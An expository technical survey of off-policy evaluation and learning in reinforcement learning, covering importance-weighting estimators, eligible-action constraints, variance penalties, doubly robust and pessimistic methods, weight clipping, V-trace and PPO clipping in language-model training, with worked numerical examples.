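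When part of the state is hidden, evaluating a new policy can require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with their length. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs a corridor with two lanes that look identical. An unknown feature of the first step determines which lane the new policy ends up in, and so its value. The logging policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6, but its choices depend on its own past actions, and it often passes through gates that reset the lane. Only episodes without a reset provide any information about the first step, and with 24 steps, about one episode in 22,000 has no reset.

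Jajoo proves that no estimator can avoid this problem. To choose correctly between the two possible environments 90% of the time, an estimator needs 43 episodes if each has 4 steps, and 143,982 if each has 24. Seven episodes from the new policy itself would be enough at any length.

### How a policy can erase a bad start

A hospital's treatment policy cannot change how ill patients are when they arrive. For any fixed policy, the episodes from each starting state should therefore have an average weight of 1. In a finite log, this average can be far from 1 for some starting states.

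This can happen without a search over many policies. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2018) compares two fixed policies in a task where each episode starts at random in a chain of 2 steps or a chain of 80. The first policy nearly always takes the action that earns rewards in the short chain, and the second nearly always takes the action that earns them in the long chain. Their true values are 1.39 and 39.6, but the median estimates from a log of random actions were 0.98 and 0.010, because the long episodes had almost no weight. Self-normalising separately for each episode length fixed the comparison in this task, where the policy did not affect the length.

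Searching over policies worsens the problem, because the search can find policies that remove exactly the starting states with poor outcomes. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, illustrate this with single decisions. In half of the contexts, one action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. In the remaining contexts, half of the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best policy earns 1 in the good contexts and −1 in the bad ones, so its true value is 0.

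Suppose there are 100 actions, and the log has 50 records with random actions, all in different contexts. Half of the contexts are good, and in one of these the logging policy chose the action with a reward of 1. A flexible policy can repeat that action and choose an unlogged action in each of the other 49 contexts. Only the successful record then has weight, so the self-normalised estimate is 1. The plain estimate is 100/50 = 2, which is higher than any possible reward. If the unlogged actions are no better than random, the policy's true value is about −1.5.

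Liu and colleagues split the estimate into three parts to show where the error comes from. Let p̂(x) be the share of records with context x, W(x) the share of the total weight on those records, v(x) the policy's true value in context x, and v̂(x) the weighted average reward there. Then

estimate = Σ p̂(x)·v(x) + Σ (W(x) − p̂(x))·v(x) + Σ W(x)·(v̂(x) − v(x)).

The paper prints the difference in the second sum with the opposite sign, but the parts only add up with the sign used here. The first sum is the policy's true value on the logged contexts, the second is the error from changing how much each context counts, and the third is the error in the estimated rewards. In the example they are about −1.5, 2.5 and 0, so the whole error comes from the second. Dropping the bad contexts adds about 1.5, and letting the one successful record stand for all the others adds about 1.

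When episodes have several steps, this problem can occur with only two actions. In another of their examples, choosing A first gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Choosing B first gives +1 half the time, and otherwise leads to a long series of further decisions that always ends in −5. The true values are 0 for A and −2 for B. With 20 further decisions, there are about a million possible sequences, so a log of 10,000 episodes will omit nearly all of them. A policy that starts with B and then follows an unlogged sequence gives zero weight to every episode that ended in −5, so its self-normalised estimate is 1 and the search selects it over A.

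*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem with real patients' records. Treatment policies trained for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died. There were no data on similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm had no bad outcomes to count against minimal treatment and favoured it.

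### Why the usual safeguards miss it

Self-normalisation corrects only for the total weight of the log. That total can be normal even when some starting states have no weight, if others have enough extra weight to make up for it.

A validation set often has the same gap as the training set. Suppose doctors treat 99% of very sick patients aggressively and the learned policy would treat none of them that way. If a validation set includes 50 such patients, there is a 61% chance that all of them were treated aggressively. In that case they have zero weight in the validation set too, and the self-normalised estimate is again too high. Choosing the policy with the best validation score favours policies with this error.

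Variance penalties and checks on the effective sample size can miss the problem when only a few starting states lose their weight. For example, suppose 10% of patients arrive very sick. Half of them die under any treatment, while 10% of the other patients die, so the true survival rate is 86%. A policy that gives the very sick patients zero weight, and everyone else a weight of 1, has an estimated survival rate of 90%. Its effective sample size is still 90% of the log's size.

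Adding a constant to make all rewards positive removes the incentive to avoid bad outcomes under plain importance weighting, but it doesn't change how self-normalised estimates rank policies. Doubly robust estimators apply the weights to the difference between actual and predicted rewards, so a policy can still get a higher estimate by avoiding records where this difference is negative.

Another option is to forbid actions that the logging policy rarely took. This doesn't help in the example with 100 actions, because the logging policy gives every action the same probability, including the 99 that are missing from the log in each context. In medical data, analysts also have to estimate the logging policy with a model. If nearly every patient's state is unique, the model may overestimate or underestimate how likely the other treatments were.

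### Allowing only actions logged nearby

Liu and colleagues instead restrict the policy to actions that appear in the log for similar states. An action is *eligible* in state x if the log contains that action in a state within a distance δ of x. After each training step, their algorithm, POELA, sets the probability of every ineligible action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It maximises a self-normalised estimate with capped weights, minus a variance penalty.

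If the 50 contexts in the example are all far apart, the policy has to repeat every logged action. The estimate then falls from 1 to about −1.5, which is accurate, but the policy is no better than the logging policy. A larger δ gives the policy more choice and also makes it easier to avoid bad records.

The guarantee assumes that the policy is smooth, meaning that its probability for any action changes by at most L times the distance between two states. For every logged state, the one-step weights of the records within δ then add up to at least

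1 − δ·L·(number of actions).

The proof starts from the weights, each of which is at least the policy's probability of the logged action because the propensity is at most 1. By smoothness, that probability is at most δ·L below the policy's probability of the same action in state x. The policy's probabilities of the eligible actions in x add up to 1, and each of these actions appears in at least one nearby record.

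This guarantee is modest. With 25 treatments, the bound is positive only if every treatment's probability changes by less than 4 percentage points within the distance δ, and the algorithm does not enforce this. Even for a perfectly smooth policy, the bound guarantees a neighbourhood a total weight of only 1, whereas a neighbourhood of 50 records would normally have a total of about 50. The bound also covers each step separately, and the factors from each step are multiplied together. An episode with a factor of ½ at each of 20 steps therefore has a weight of about one in a million.

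The restriction disappears as the log grows, because every action the logging policy sometimes takes will eventually appear near every state. Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's value approaches the best value in the set of policies, provided that the set is finite and the cap on the weights rises more slowly than the number of episodes.

### The tumour simulator

POELA was tested on a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours under chemotherapy. Each month for 30 months, the policy chooses whether to give the drug. The reward rises with how much the tumour shrinks and falls with the amount of drug given. The policy's inputs are the tumour's size, the drug concentration and the month, but they don't include everything that affects the tumour's growth. The logging policy followed a nine-month schedule 70% of the time and otherwise acted at random.

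Two of the competing methods also maximise importance-weighted estimates. PO-CRM is similar to Norm-POEM with a neural network, and PO-μ forbids actions with a low logging probability. The other two, BCQ and PQL, are value-based. On the scale in the table, random treatment scores 0 and the best policy trained directly on the simulator scores 100. The overestimate is the policy's score on the validation data minus its true value. In the Markov version, the state includes the missing information and the reward is immediate. All figures are averages over five runs, with standard errors for the true values.

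| Method | True value | Overestimate | True value, Markov version | Overestimate, Markov version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POELA | 95.9 ± 1.7 | −1.3 | 89.5 ± 1.3 | 5.1 |
| PO-μ | 77.0 ± 13.8 | 16.1 | 69.2 ± 10.2 | 24.9 |
| PO-CRM | 77.3 ± 14.6 | 15.7 | 63.3 ± 13.3 | 30.8 |
| BCQ | 13.6 ± 0.2 | 80.5 | 82.7 ± 15.2 | 14.8 |
| PQL | 19.6 ± 5.7 | 74.5 | 100.0 ± 0.4 | −2.7 |

POELA's estimate was much more accurate than those of the importance-sampling methods it was compared with, and its results varied less. But its lead of about 19 points in true value is less than one and a half standard errors, so five runs are too few to establish how large the lead is. The test was also a poor one for PO-μ, because every propensity was either 0.15 or 0.85. A limit below 0.15 excludes nothing, and a limit between the two values leaves only the nine-month schedule, which scores 68.1.

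In the Markov version, PQL was almost perfect and beat POELA by ten points. The value-based methods scored low in the original version partly because of how Liu and colleagues chose the final policy. When they kept the policy with the best validation score during training instead of the last one, BCQ rose to 57.8 and PQL to 74.8. When they also used a neural network's estimate of the logging policy, BCQ reached 92.9, close to POELA's 94.2.

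### The sepsis records

The second test used the records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis. At each of up to 20 steps, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues estimated the doctors' propensities from the 100 most similar records, and considered only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation data. The table gives the results for 2,995 test patients.

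| Policy | Estimated value | 95% lower and upper bounds | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| POELA | 92.3 | 90.9, 95.8 | 437 |
| PO-μ | 90.2 | 87.2, 93.3 | 298 |
| PO-CRM | 86.9 | 83.5, 89.7 | 289 |
| BCQ | 25.6 | 7.9, 41.9 | 207 |
| PQL | 27.0 | 13.4, 42.5 | 218 |
| Doctors | 81.1 | 79.8, 82.2 | 2,995 |

Nobody knows the true values of these policies, because no patient was treated according to them. The estimates come from the same self-normalised estimator that a policy can exploit by avoiding bad starting points. Gottesman and colleagues had tested several estimators on sepsis records from the same database. The ranges of their estimates were so wide that the researchers could not draw firm conclusions about how a learned policy compared with the doctors, random treatment or no treatment.

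The weights do suggest that POELA appears to avoid fewer deaths in the training data than PO-μ and PO-CRM. Episodes that ended in death made up 2.8% of POELA's total weight, compared with 0.1% for PO-μ and 0.3% for PO-CRM. Since death earns 0 and survival 100, these shares correspond to training estimates of 97.2, 99.9 and 99.7. All three are well above the test estimates, but POELA's is the closest.

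Raising δ from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the training estimate from 91.6 to 99.1 and reduced the effective sample size on the test data from 1,278 to 543. The test estimate was highest at 0.8.

POELA's advantage was clearest when Liu and colleagues removed the minimum effective sample size. Its effective sample size on the test data was still 528, while PO-μ and PO-CRM fell to 21 and PQL to 1.3. PQL had the highest estimated value, 96.3, but that estimate was based on the equivalent of little more than one patient.

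The ranking by estimated value is less certain. PO-CRM scored 85.5 and POELA 85.0 when a neural network estimated the doctors' propensities and the policy with the best validation score during training was used.

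## Variance penalties, reward models and caution about unseen actions

Self-normalisation corrects the total weight of the logged records, and eligible-action constraints limit what a policy may do. Most other safeguards either reduce the noise in the estimates or penalise noisy estimates. They help when a search compares policies whose estimates differ in precision, but they do much less to restrain a policy that can treat every record separately.

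### Penalising the variance

*Counterfactual risk minimisation* starts from an upper bound on the true risk. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims assume that losses lie between −1 and 0 and cap the importance weights at M. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy h in the class then satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(18·Var(h)·Q/n) + 15·M·Q/(n − 1).

R̂(h) is the inverse propensity estimate with capped weights, and Var(h) is the sample variance of the weighted losses. Q is log(10·N/δ), where N is roughly the number of policies needed to approximate the whole class on 2n records. No loss is positive, so capping the weights can only raise the estimated risk, and the upper bound still holds.

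The last term is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the choice. Dropping it and replacing the constants with an adjustable strength c gives the training objective

R̂(h) + c·√(Var(h)/n).

If two policies have the same estimated risk, the learner now chooses the one with the less noisy estimate. The bound gives no useful guarantee for a policy that can treat each record separately, because N is then at least 2²ⁿ and the last term is more than 20·M.

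POEM minimises this objective. It replaces the square root of the variance with an upper bound, because the bound is a sum over records and the square root isn't, and it recalculates the bound after each pass through the data. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example over ten runs. Both learners cap the weights, so they differ only in the penalty.

| Dataset | Logging policy | No penalty | POEM | Trained on full labels |
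|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

POEM's advantage was statistically significant on all four datasets but large only on TMC. Training without the penalty achieved most of the improvement over the logging policy. These figures are for training on the whole log at once. The penalty mattered more with small batches, where it cut the loss on Scene from 1.519 to 1.143.

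A policy can also drive the variance penalty to zero by avoiding every logged action. Its estimated risk is then 0 too, so if losses are positive, it minimises both parts of the objective. The losses therefore have to be rescaled to lie between −1 and 0, by subtracting the largest possible loss and dividing by the range. This makes an estimate of 0 the worst possible instead of the best. But if c is too large, every other policy's objective rises above 0, and the policy that avoids the logged actions minimises the objective again. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest keeping c small enough that the logging policy's objective is negative.

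A policy that copies the log can also avoid the variance penalty. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, if every logged loss is −1 and the weights are not capped below 1,000, the copying policy has a weighted loss of exactly −1,000 on each record. The variance of these losses is zero, so the policy's objective is −1,000 for any value of c.

### Adding a reward model

The *direct method* evaluates a policy by averaging a reward model's predictions r̂(x, a) for the actions the policy would take. Its estimates have low variance, but any error in the model becomes a bias. The *doubly robust* estimator uses the log to correct the model:

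(1/n) · Σ [ Σ h(a|xᵢ)·r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ·(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ],

where the inner sum runs over all actions a.

To see why it has two chances to be right, take a policy that always chooses action a in context x. Let r be that action's true expected reward, p its true propensity and p̂ the propensity the analyst uses. The logging policy chose a with probability p, and the correction then has a weight of 1/p̂, so the estimate averages

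r̂ + (p/p̂)·(r − r̂) = r + (r̂ − r)·(1 − p/p̂).

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) shows that the doubly robust estimator's bias is the product of the model's error and the relative error in the propensity, so it vanishes if either is zero. In the headline example, B has a click rate of 0.5 and a propensity of 0.2. If the model predicts 0.6 and the analyst uses a propensity of 0.25, the direct method gives 0.6, inverse propensity scoring gives 0.4 and the doubly robust estimator gives 0.52. But badly underestimating the propensity can make the correction harmful. If the analyst uses 0.05, the doubly robust estimate is 0.2, further from the truth than the model's 0.6.

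When the propensities are known, the reason to add a model is to reduce variance. For the policy that always shows B, the variance per record is 2.25 under inverse propensity scoring and 1.29 with the model that predicts 0.6. Even a perfect model, which predicts 0.5, leaves a variance of 1.25, because each visitor either clicks or doesn't, and the correction multiplies the difference from 0.5 by a weight of 5. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) makes the same point about noisy rewards and also shrinks the weights.

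Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine classification datasets with uniformly random logging. The direct method was heavily biased because its linear model fitted the losses poorly, while the doubly robust estimator was unbiased and had a lower error than inverse propensity scoring. Adding a reward model doesn't always give the most accurate estimates, though. On the ZOZOTOWN logs, Gupta and colleagues measured an average relative error of 11.4% for the doubly robust estimator, slightly more than for self-normalisation, which doesn't use a reward model.

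### Cross-fitting

The derivation assumes that the reward model is chosen without using the log. If a flexible model is trained on the same records, it can predict every logged reward exactly. All the corrections rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) are then zero, and the doubly robust estimator reduces to the direct method. The model may still be badly wrong about actions the log doesn't contain, but the corrections can no longer reveal those errors.

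*Cross-fitting* keeps overfitting from distorting the corrections. The analyst divides the log into several parts and, for each part, fits the reward model on the others. Each record's prediction then comes from a model that wasn't trained on it, and the final estimate averages over the parts. Economists use the same procedure in *double machine learning*, which combines it with formulas in which small errors in the fitted models nearly cancel, as they do in the product above. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) warns that plain inverse propensity scoring lacks this property and shouldn't be combined with propensities from a generic learning algorithm. It also reports that the results can change substantially with the choice of algorithm, and that the random split adds some noise.

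But *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the estimate is unbiased only for a policy chosen without using the logged data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that a flexible policy trained on a cross-fitted objective can go wrong even when the reward model is exactly right.

In their example, action 1 always earns 0, while action 2 earns 1 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of −0.5. The logging policy picks each action half the time. If a record shows action 2 earning 1, the objective for choosing action 2 there is −0.5 + 2 × (1 − (−0.5)) = 2.5, so a flexible policy repeats action 2. This happens in a quarter of the records, and in the others the policy chooses action 1. Its estimated value averages 0.625, but its true value on the logged contexts is −0.125. A policy that relied only on the reward model would always choose action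 1 and earn 0.

### Subtracting the best constant

A reward model that predicts the same number β everywhere turns the doubly robust estimator into inverse propensity scoring with a baseline. No model needs fitting, and the only question is which constant to use. The formula that Gupta and colleagues derived for training, which minimises the variance of the gradient, is

β = E[(‖∇h‖²/p²)·r] / E[‖∇h‖²/p²],

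where ∇h is the gradient of the policy's probability for the logged action. This is a weighted average of the logged rewards. It gives the most weight to rare actions whose probabilities are most sensitive to the policy's parameters, since these add the most noise to a training step.

Its advantage over BanditNet came in training with small batches. Gupta and colleagues also trained on the whole log at once, using a different baseline that minimises the variance of the estimated value. Those policies improved faster than the ones trained with the self-normalised estimator but ended up about as good.

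The proof by Jeunen and Gupta that the best baseline is at least as accurate as self-normalisation in large logs applies to a fixed policy. It assumes independent records, bounded rewards and bounded weights, and it allows for an error that shrinks as 1/n². The advantage in variance is

(V − β)²·Var(w)/n,

where V is the policy's true value and β the best baseline. It is zero only if the two are equal or the weights don't vary.

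Bounded weights can still be very large. One step of the proof shows that the mean weight falls below ½ with probability at most exp(−n/(2W²)), where n is the number of records in the log and W is the largest weight. If W is 1,000, this bound is useless until the log has millions of records. Jeunen and Gupta themselves describe self-normalisation as a convenient default for very small samples.

A constant baseline doesn't stop a flexible policy from exploiting the log either, because changing β only changes which records the policy copies.

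### Optimising a lower bound

A cautious designer can give up on unbiasedness and select the policy with the highest *lower bound* on its value. This approach is called *pessimism*, and counterfactual risk minimisation is an early version of it. Let L(h) be a bound that is below the true value V(h) for every policy at once, let ĥ be the policy with the highest bound, and let h* be the best policy. Then

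V(ĥ) ≥ L(ĥ) ≥ L(h*).

The chosen policy is therefore worse than the best one by at most V(h*) − L(h*). This limit depends on how well the log covers the best policy, and the estimates for bad policies can be arbitrarily noisy as long as their lower bounds hold.

Many earlier methods subtract an explicit penalty based on a symmetric margin of error. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, argue that this is wasteful. When rewards are never negative, a few huge weights can make an estimate far too high, but nothing comparable can make it far too low. So it is enough to restrain the high side. Their *implicit exploration* estimator does this by adding a constant γ to every propensity:

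(1/n) · Σ h(aᵢ|xᵢ)·rᵢ/(pᵢ + γ).

Its bias is exactly −γ·C(h), where C(h) is the average of Σ h(a|x)·r(x, a)/(p(a|x) + γ) over contexts, with r(x, a) the expected reward. Policies that rely on rare actions have a large C(h) and lose the most. For a class of N policies, the one with the highest estimate is worse than the best by at most

log(2N/δ)/(γn) + 2γ·C(h*)

with probability 1 − δ. This needs no minimum propensity, whereas many earlier guarantees fail if the logging policy gives a single action a probability of zero in a single context. If the best policy always shows headline B and the class has 1,000 policies, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.17 clicks per visitor with 10,000 records and 0.02 with a million, using the γ that Gabbianelli and colleagues recommend.

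*Logarithmic smoothing*, from Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, compresses each weighted reward instead. For rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate is

V̂(h) = (1/(λn)) · Σ log(1 + λ·wᵢ·rᵢ).

When λ·w·r is small, each logarithm divided by λ is close to w·r − λ·(w·r)²/2, so the formula already penalises noisy estimates. The contribution of large values grows only logarithmically, so the estimator softly caps the weights. For a fixed policy, the true value is at least V̂(h) − log(1/δ)/(λn) with probability 1 − δ. The subtracted term is the same for every policy, so a search can maximise V̂ directly.

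Sakhi and colleagues compared the resulting bounds on a dataset with 16,384 records. Their bound was within 3.5% of the true value, compared with 4.1% for implicit exploration and 13.8% for the kind of variance bound that POEM builds on. They also tested how well the methods selected among four policies in 110 scenarios. Plain and self-normalised estimates sometimes picked a policy worse than the logging policy, but the pessimistic methods never did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as self-normalisation.

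These results don't establish that pessimism is always best. Gabbianelli and colleagues call its optimality "contentious", because in the simplest decision problems greedy and even optimistic methods meet the same worst-case standard. In their experiments, raising small propensities to a minimum value worked about as well as implicit exploration.

### One log, several objectives

Suppose a site has four headlines and a log of 100 visitors. The logging policy shows A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.47, 0.02 and 0.01. In the log, 51 visitors saw A and 15 of them clicked, 47 saw B and 24 clicked, two saw C and both clicked, and nobody saw D. The editors consider four policies, which always show A, B, C and D respectively.

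| Objective | A | B | C | D | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True click rate (unknown) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0 | C |
| With a baseline of 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.41 | C |
| Variance penalty, c = 1 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0 | B |
| Variance penalty, c = 6 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −3.22 | 0 | D |
| Implicit exploration, γ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0 | B |
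| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0 | B |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0 | C |

Two lucky clicks make C look best under inverse propensity scoring. The baseline, here the average click rate in the log, doesn't help with C, and it gives D a respectable score although nobody saw that headline. A moderate variance penalty finds B, but one six times as strong selects D, because a headline with no data has no measured variance. Gabbianelli and colleagues warn about this kind of excess, in which a learner prefers policies that have never earned any reward. The smoothed estimators can't make that mistake here, because a policy with no logged reward scores 0 and the others score more, but C wins again if there is too little smoothing.

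If the policy can recognise each visitor, it can repeat the headline that each of the 41 clicking visitors clicked, and its estimated value under inverse propensity scoring is then 1.81. Logarithmic smoothing with λ = 0.1 reduces this to 1.09 and implicit exploration to 0.84, but no policy has a true value above 0.5. Copying the clicks still maximises both smoothed objectives, because each objective rises with the probability of every rewarded action. The lower bound remains valid only after a correction for the number of policies. There are 4¹⁰⁰ ways to assign headlines to these visitors, so at 95% confidence the correction subtracts about 14.

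*PAC-Bayesian* bounds can handle such large classes. They treat a policy as a random choice among fixed rules. Before seeing the log, the designer picks a distribution over the rules, called the prior, and training moves to another distribution. The bound replaces the logarithm of the number of policies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far training has moved from the prior. The penalty is this divergence divided by λn.

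Whether this works depends on the prior. One prior draws a headline for each visitor independently, with the logging policy's probabilities. The penalty for copying the 41 clicks is then 3.6, far more than the 1.09 gained, but the penalty for showing B to everyone is 7.6. Another prior draws one headline for all visitors, with the same probabilities. The penalty for showing B to everyone is then only 0.08, which leaves a score of 0.39, slightly more than the logging policy's 0.36. Both priors reproduce the logging policy exactly, but only the second, which favours simple rules, lets the learner find the better headline.

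Sakhi and colleagues trained linear policies this way in 200 scenarios, using a slightly modified estimator. On average, the policies achieved 37% of the possible improvement over the logging policy, and the bound guaranteed 26%. The policies were about as good as those from the corresponding bound for implicit exploration. The method requires rewards that are never negative, so it can't use the doubly robust estimator, whose corrections can be positive or negative. Another weakness, noted in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025), is that the variance-like term in the guarantee doesn't go to zero even when the logging policy is already optimal. The paper proposes adjusting the objective and retraining on all past data as new batches arrive.

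## What clipping removes and what bias it brings back

Many of the methods described so far cap the importance weights, which reduces the variance but makes the estimate biased. For a policy fixed in advance, a short calculation gives the size and direction of the bias. Clipping in language-model training is harder to assess, because it changes which tokens the model learns from as well as how much each token counts.

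### The bias of a capped weight

*Truncation* replaces every weight w above a cap M by M. The full weight is the capped weight plus the excess, w = min(w, M) + max(w − M, 0), and the uncapped estimate averages the policy's true value. The truncated estimate therefore has a bias of

−E[max(w − M, 0)·r],

which is minus the expected product of the reward and the part of the weight above the cap.

Suppose the logging policy took an action with probability 0.01, the new policy always takes it, and the action always earns a reward of 1. The new policy's true value is 1. The weight is 100 on the 1% of records that contain the action and 0 on the rest, so the uncapped estimate averages 0.01 × 100 = 1. With the weight capped at 10, the estimate averages 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, however long the log is.

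This bias makes policies that rely on rarely logged actions look worse than they are when rewards are positive, and better than they are when rewards are negative. Suppose action A has a propensity of 0.99 and always earns −0.5, while action B has a propensity of 0.01 and always earns −1. With a cap of 10, the estimate averages −0.5 for a policy that always chooses A and −0.1 for one that always chooses B. A search would pick B, the worse action, even with unlimited data. Adding 1 to every reward changes the two averages to 0.5 and 0, and the search picks A. This is one reason POEM, which caps its weights, needs losses that are never positive.

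### Choosing the cap

In the example with a reward of 1, the truncated estimate has a squared bias of (1 − M/100)² and a variance of 0.0099·M²/n for a log of n records. Their sum, the mean squared error, is lowest at

M = 100/(1 + 99/n).

The best cap rises with the number of records, from 10 for 11 records to about 50 for 100 and 91 for 1,000. With 11 records, the best cap reduces the root mean squared error from 3 to 0.95, even though it makes the estimate badly biased.

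An analyst who doesn't know the true rewards can still put upper limits on the bias and variance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the size of the bias is at most d₂/(4M), where d₂ is the second moment of the weights, because w − M is at most w²/(4M). The variance is at most M/n, because the square of a capped weight is at most M·w and the weights average 1.

*Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits truncated importance sampling to a 2008 paper by Ionides, who recommended a cap that grows in proportion to √n. With M = √n, the variance is at most 1/√n even if d₂ is infinite, and the bias goes to zero as the log grows. If d₂ is finite, the bias and the standard deviation both shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, so truncation doesn't slow convergence. In the example, the cap reaches 100 at 10,000 records and has no effect after that.

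*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses a separate cap on the weights for each candidate policy by minimising a mean squared error. The formula it derives for the best cap works for any class of policies. But this criterion measures accuracy for one policy at a time, and a policy that can fit every record can still copy the logged actions that received positive rewards, whatever the cap.

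### How V-trace changes the policy it evaluates

In large reinforcement-learning systems, many programs collect experience in parallel, often with slightly outdated copies of the policy. *IMPALA* (2018) introduced *V-trace*, which uses capped weights to correct for this delay when estimating the value of each state. At each step, V-trace adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state and subtracts the current estimate. It multiplies this error by the capped weight, min(w, M), and adjusts the estimates until the weighted errors average zero.

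At that point, the value of a state is a weighted average over actions, with weights proportional to min(M·p, h), where M is the cap, p is the logging policy's probability and h is the new policy's. V-trace therefore gives the exact value of a different policy, one that chooses actions in those proportions. In the headline example, a cap of 1 gives both headlines a weight of 0.2, so V-trace evaluates a policy that shows each headline half the time. That policy's value is 0.375, between the logging policy's 0.30 and the new policy's 0.45. Plain truncation with the same cap would give 0.15, which is lower than the click rate of either headline. A cap of 2 raises V-trace's estimate to about 0.42, and a cap of 4 or more gives the correct 0.45.

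V-trace has a second cap, on the weights that carry later errors back to earlier states. That cap affects how quickly the estimates settle and how noisy they are, but not the values they settle on.

### PPO's clipped objective

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, handles large ratios differently. Let ρ be a token's importance ratio (its new probability divided by its old one), and let A be the advantage. For each token, PPO maximises

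min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it is outside, and ε is usually 0.2. The result depends on the sign of the advantage.

| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Effect of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up to 1 + ε | ρ·A | Raises the token's probability |
| Positive | Above 1 + ε | (1 + ε)·A | None, because the objective is flat |
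| Negative | Below 1 − ε | (1 − ε)·A | None, because the objective is flat |
| Negative | 1 − ε or more | ρ·A | Lowers the token's probability |

PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so its objective never exceeds ρ·A, whether the advantage is positive or negative. Ordinary truncation would also cap large ratios when the advantage is negative, which would bias the objective upward. PPO avoids this bias by leaving those ratios uncapped. But the update is proportional to ρ·A, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10 gets ten times the usual update, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch.

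When the advantage is negative, *dual clipping* stops PPO's objective from falling below c·A, where c is a constant such as 3. This protects the batch from extreme updates, but with c = 3, a bad token whose probability has more than tripled gets no gradient to bring that probability back down.

PPO clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further out of range, but the ratio can still move because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. The first update on each batch is never clipped, since every ratio is then 1.

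*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on PPO's error that includes a clipping term proportional to κ·(1 + 1/ε)². Here κ bounds how far the policy moves from the one that produced the batch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A narrower clipping range (smaller ε) raises the bound on the bias, while a smaller policy change lowers it. The term for drift between the two policies has the same constant but is proportional to κ·(1 + √H)² for episodes of H steps. With ε = 0.2 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the drift term is about 30 times the clipping term. Both terms are worst-case bounds with conservative constants, and the theorem doesn't cover neural networks in general.

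### Why rare tokens reach the limit first

The upper limit applies to the ratio, so the probabilities of likely tokens can rise much more in absolute terms. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops getting upward updates at 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, so the upper limit never stops it, or any other token that starts above about 0.83.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training reasoning models, identifies this asymmetry as a cause of *entropy collapse*. A model's *entropy* measures how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens. When entropy collapses, the model writes nearly the same response every time. The experiments used *GRPO*, a common version of PPO. Its baseline is the average reward for the same prompt, and it divides the advantage by the standard deviation of those rewards. The tokens that reached the upper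 limit had an average probability below 0.2.

DAPO's remedy is to raise the upper limit to 1.28 and leave the lower one at 0.8, because a wider lower range would let training push unlikely tokens down to zero. A token with probability 0.01 can still rise only to 0.0128 in one batch, but the increases compound. If it reached the limit on every batch, it would rise to 0.5 in 16 batches, compared with 22 under the old limit. The wider range kept the entropy higher and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 36% to 38%. DAPO's full set of changes raised the score from 30% to 50%, so most of the improvement came from the other changes.

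Clipping can also help rare responses. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to write formal proofs and found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs. The objective rewards the same relative increase equally for rare and common proofs, so the paper attributes the problem to the optimiser. With several passes over each batch, the likely proofs reached the clipping limit first, and later updates acted on the rare ones. With two passes and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model solved 8,008 of 9,600 problems, compared with 7,860 for standard GRPO and 7,707 for the starting model.

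### Clipping the weight but keeping the token

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that PPO's clipping rule dropped words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" from training updates. These words often mark a change of direction in the model's reasoning. The starting model gave them low probabilities, so their ratios rose quickly. The developers used each batch for 16 rounds of updates, but these words were out of range after the first update and contributed nothing to the rest. A wider upper range like DAPO's helped less in this setting.

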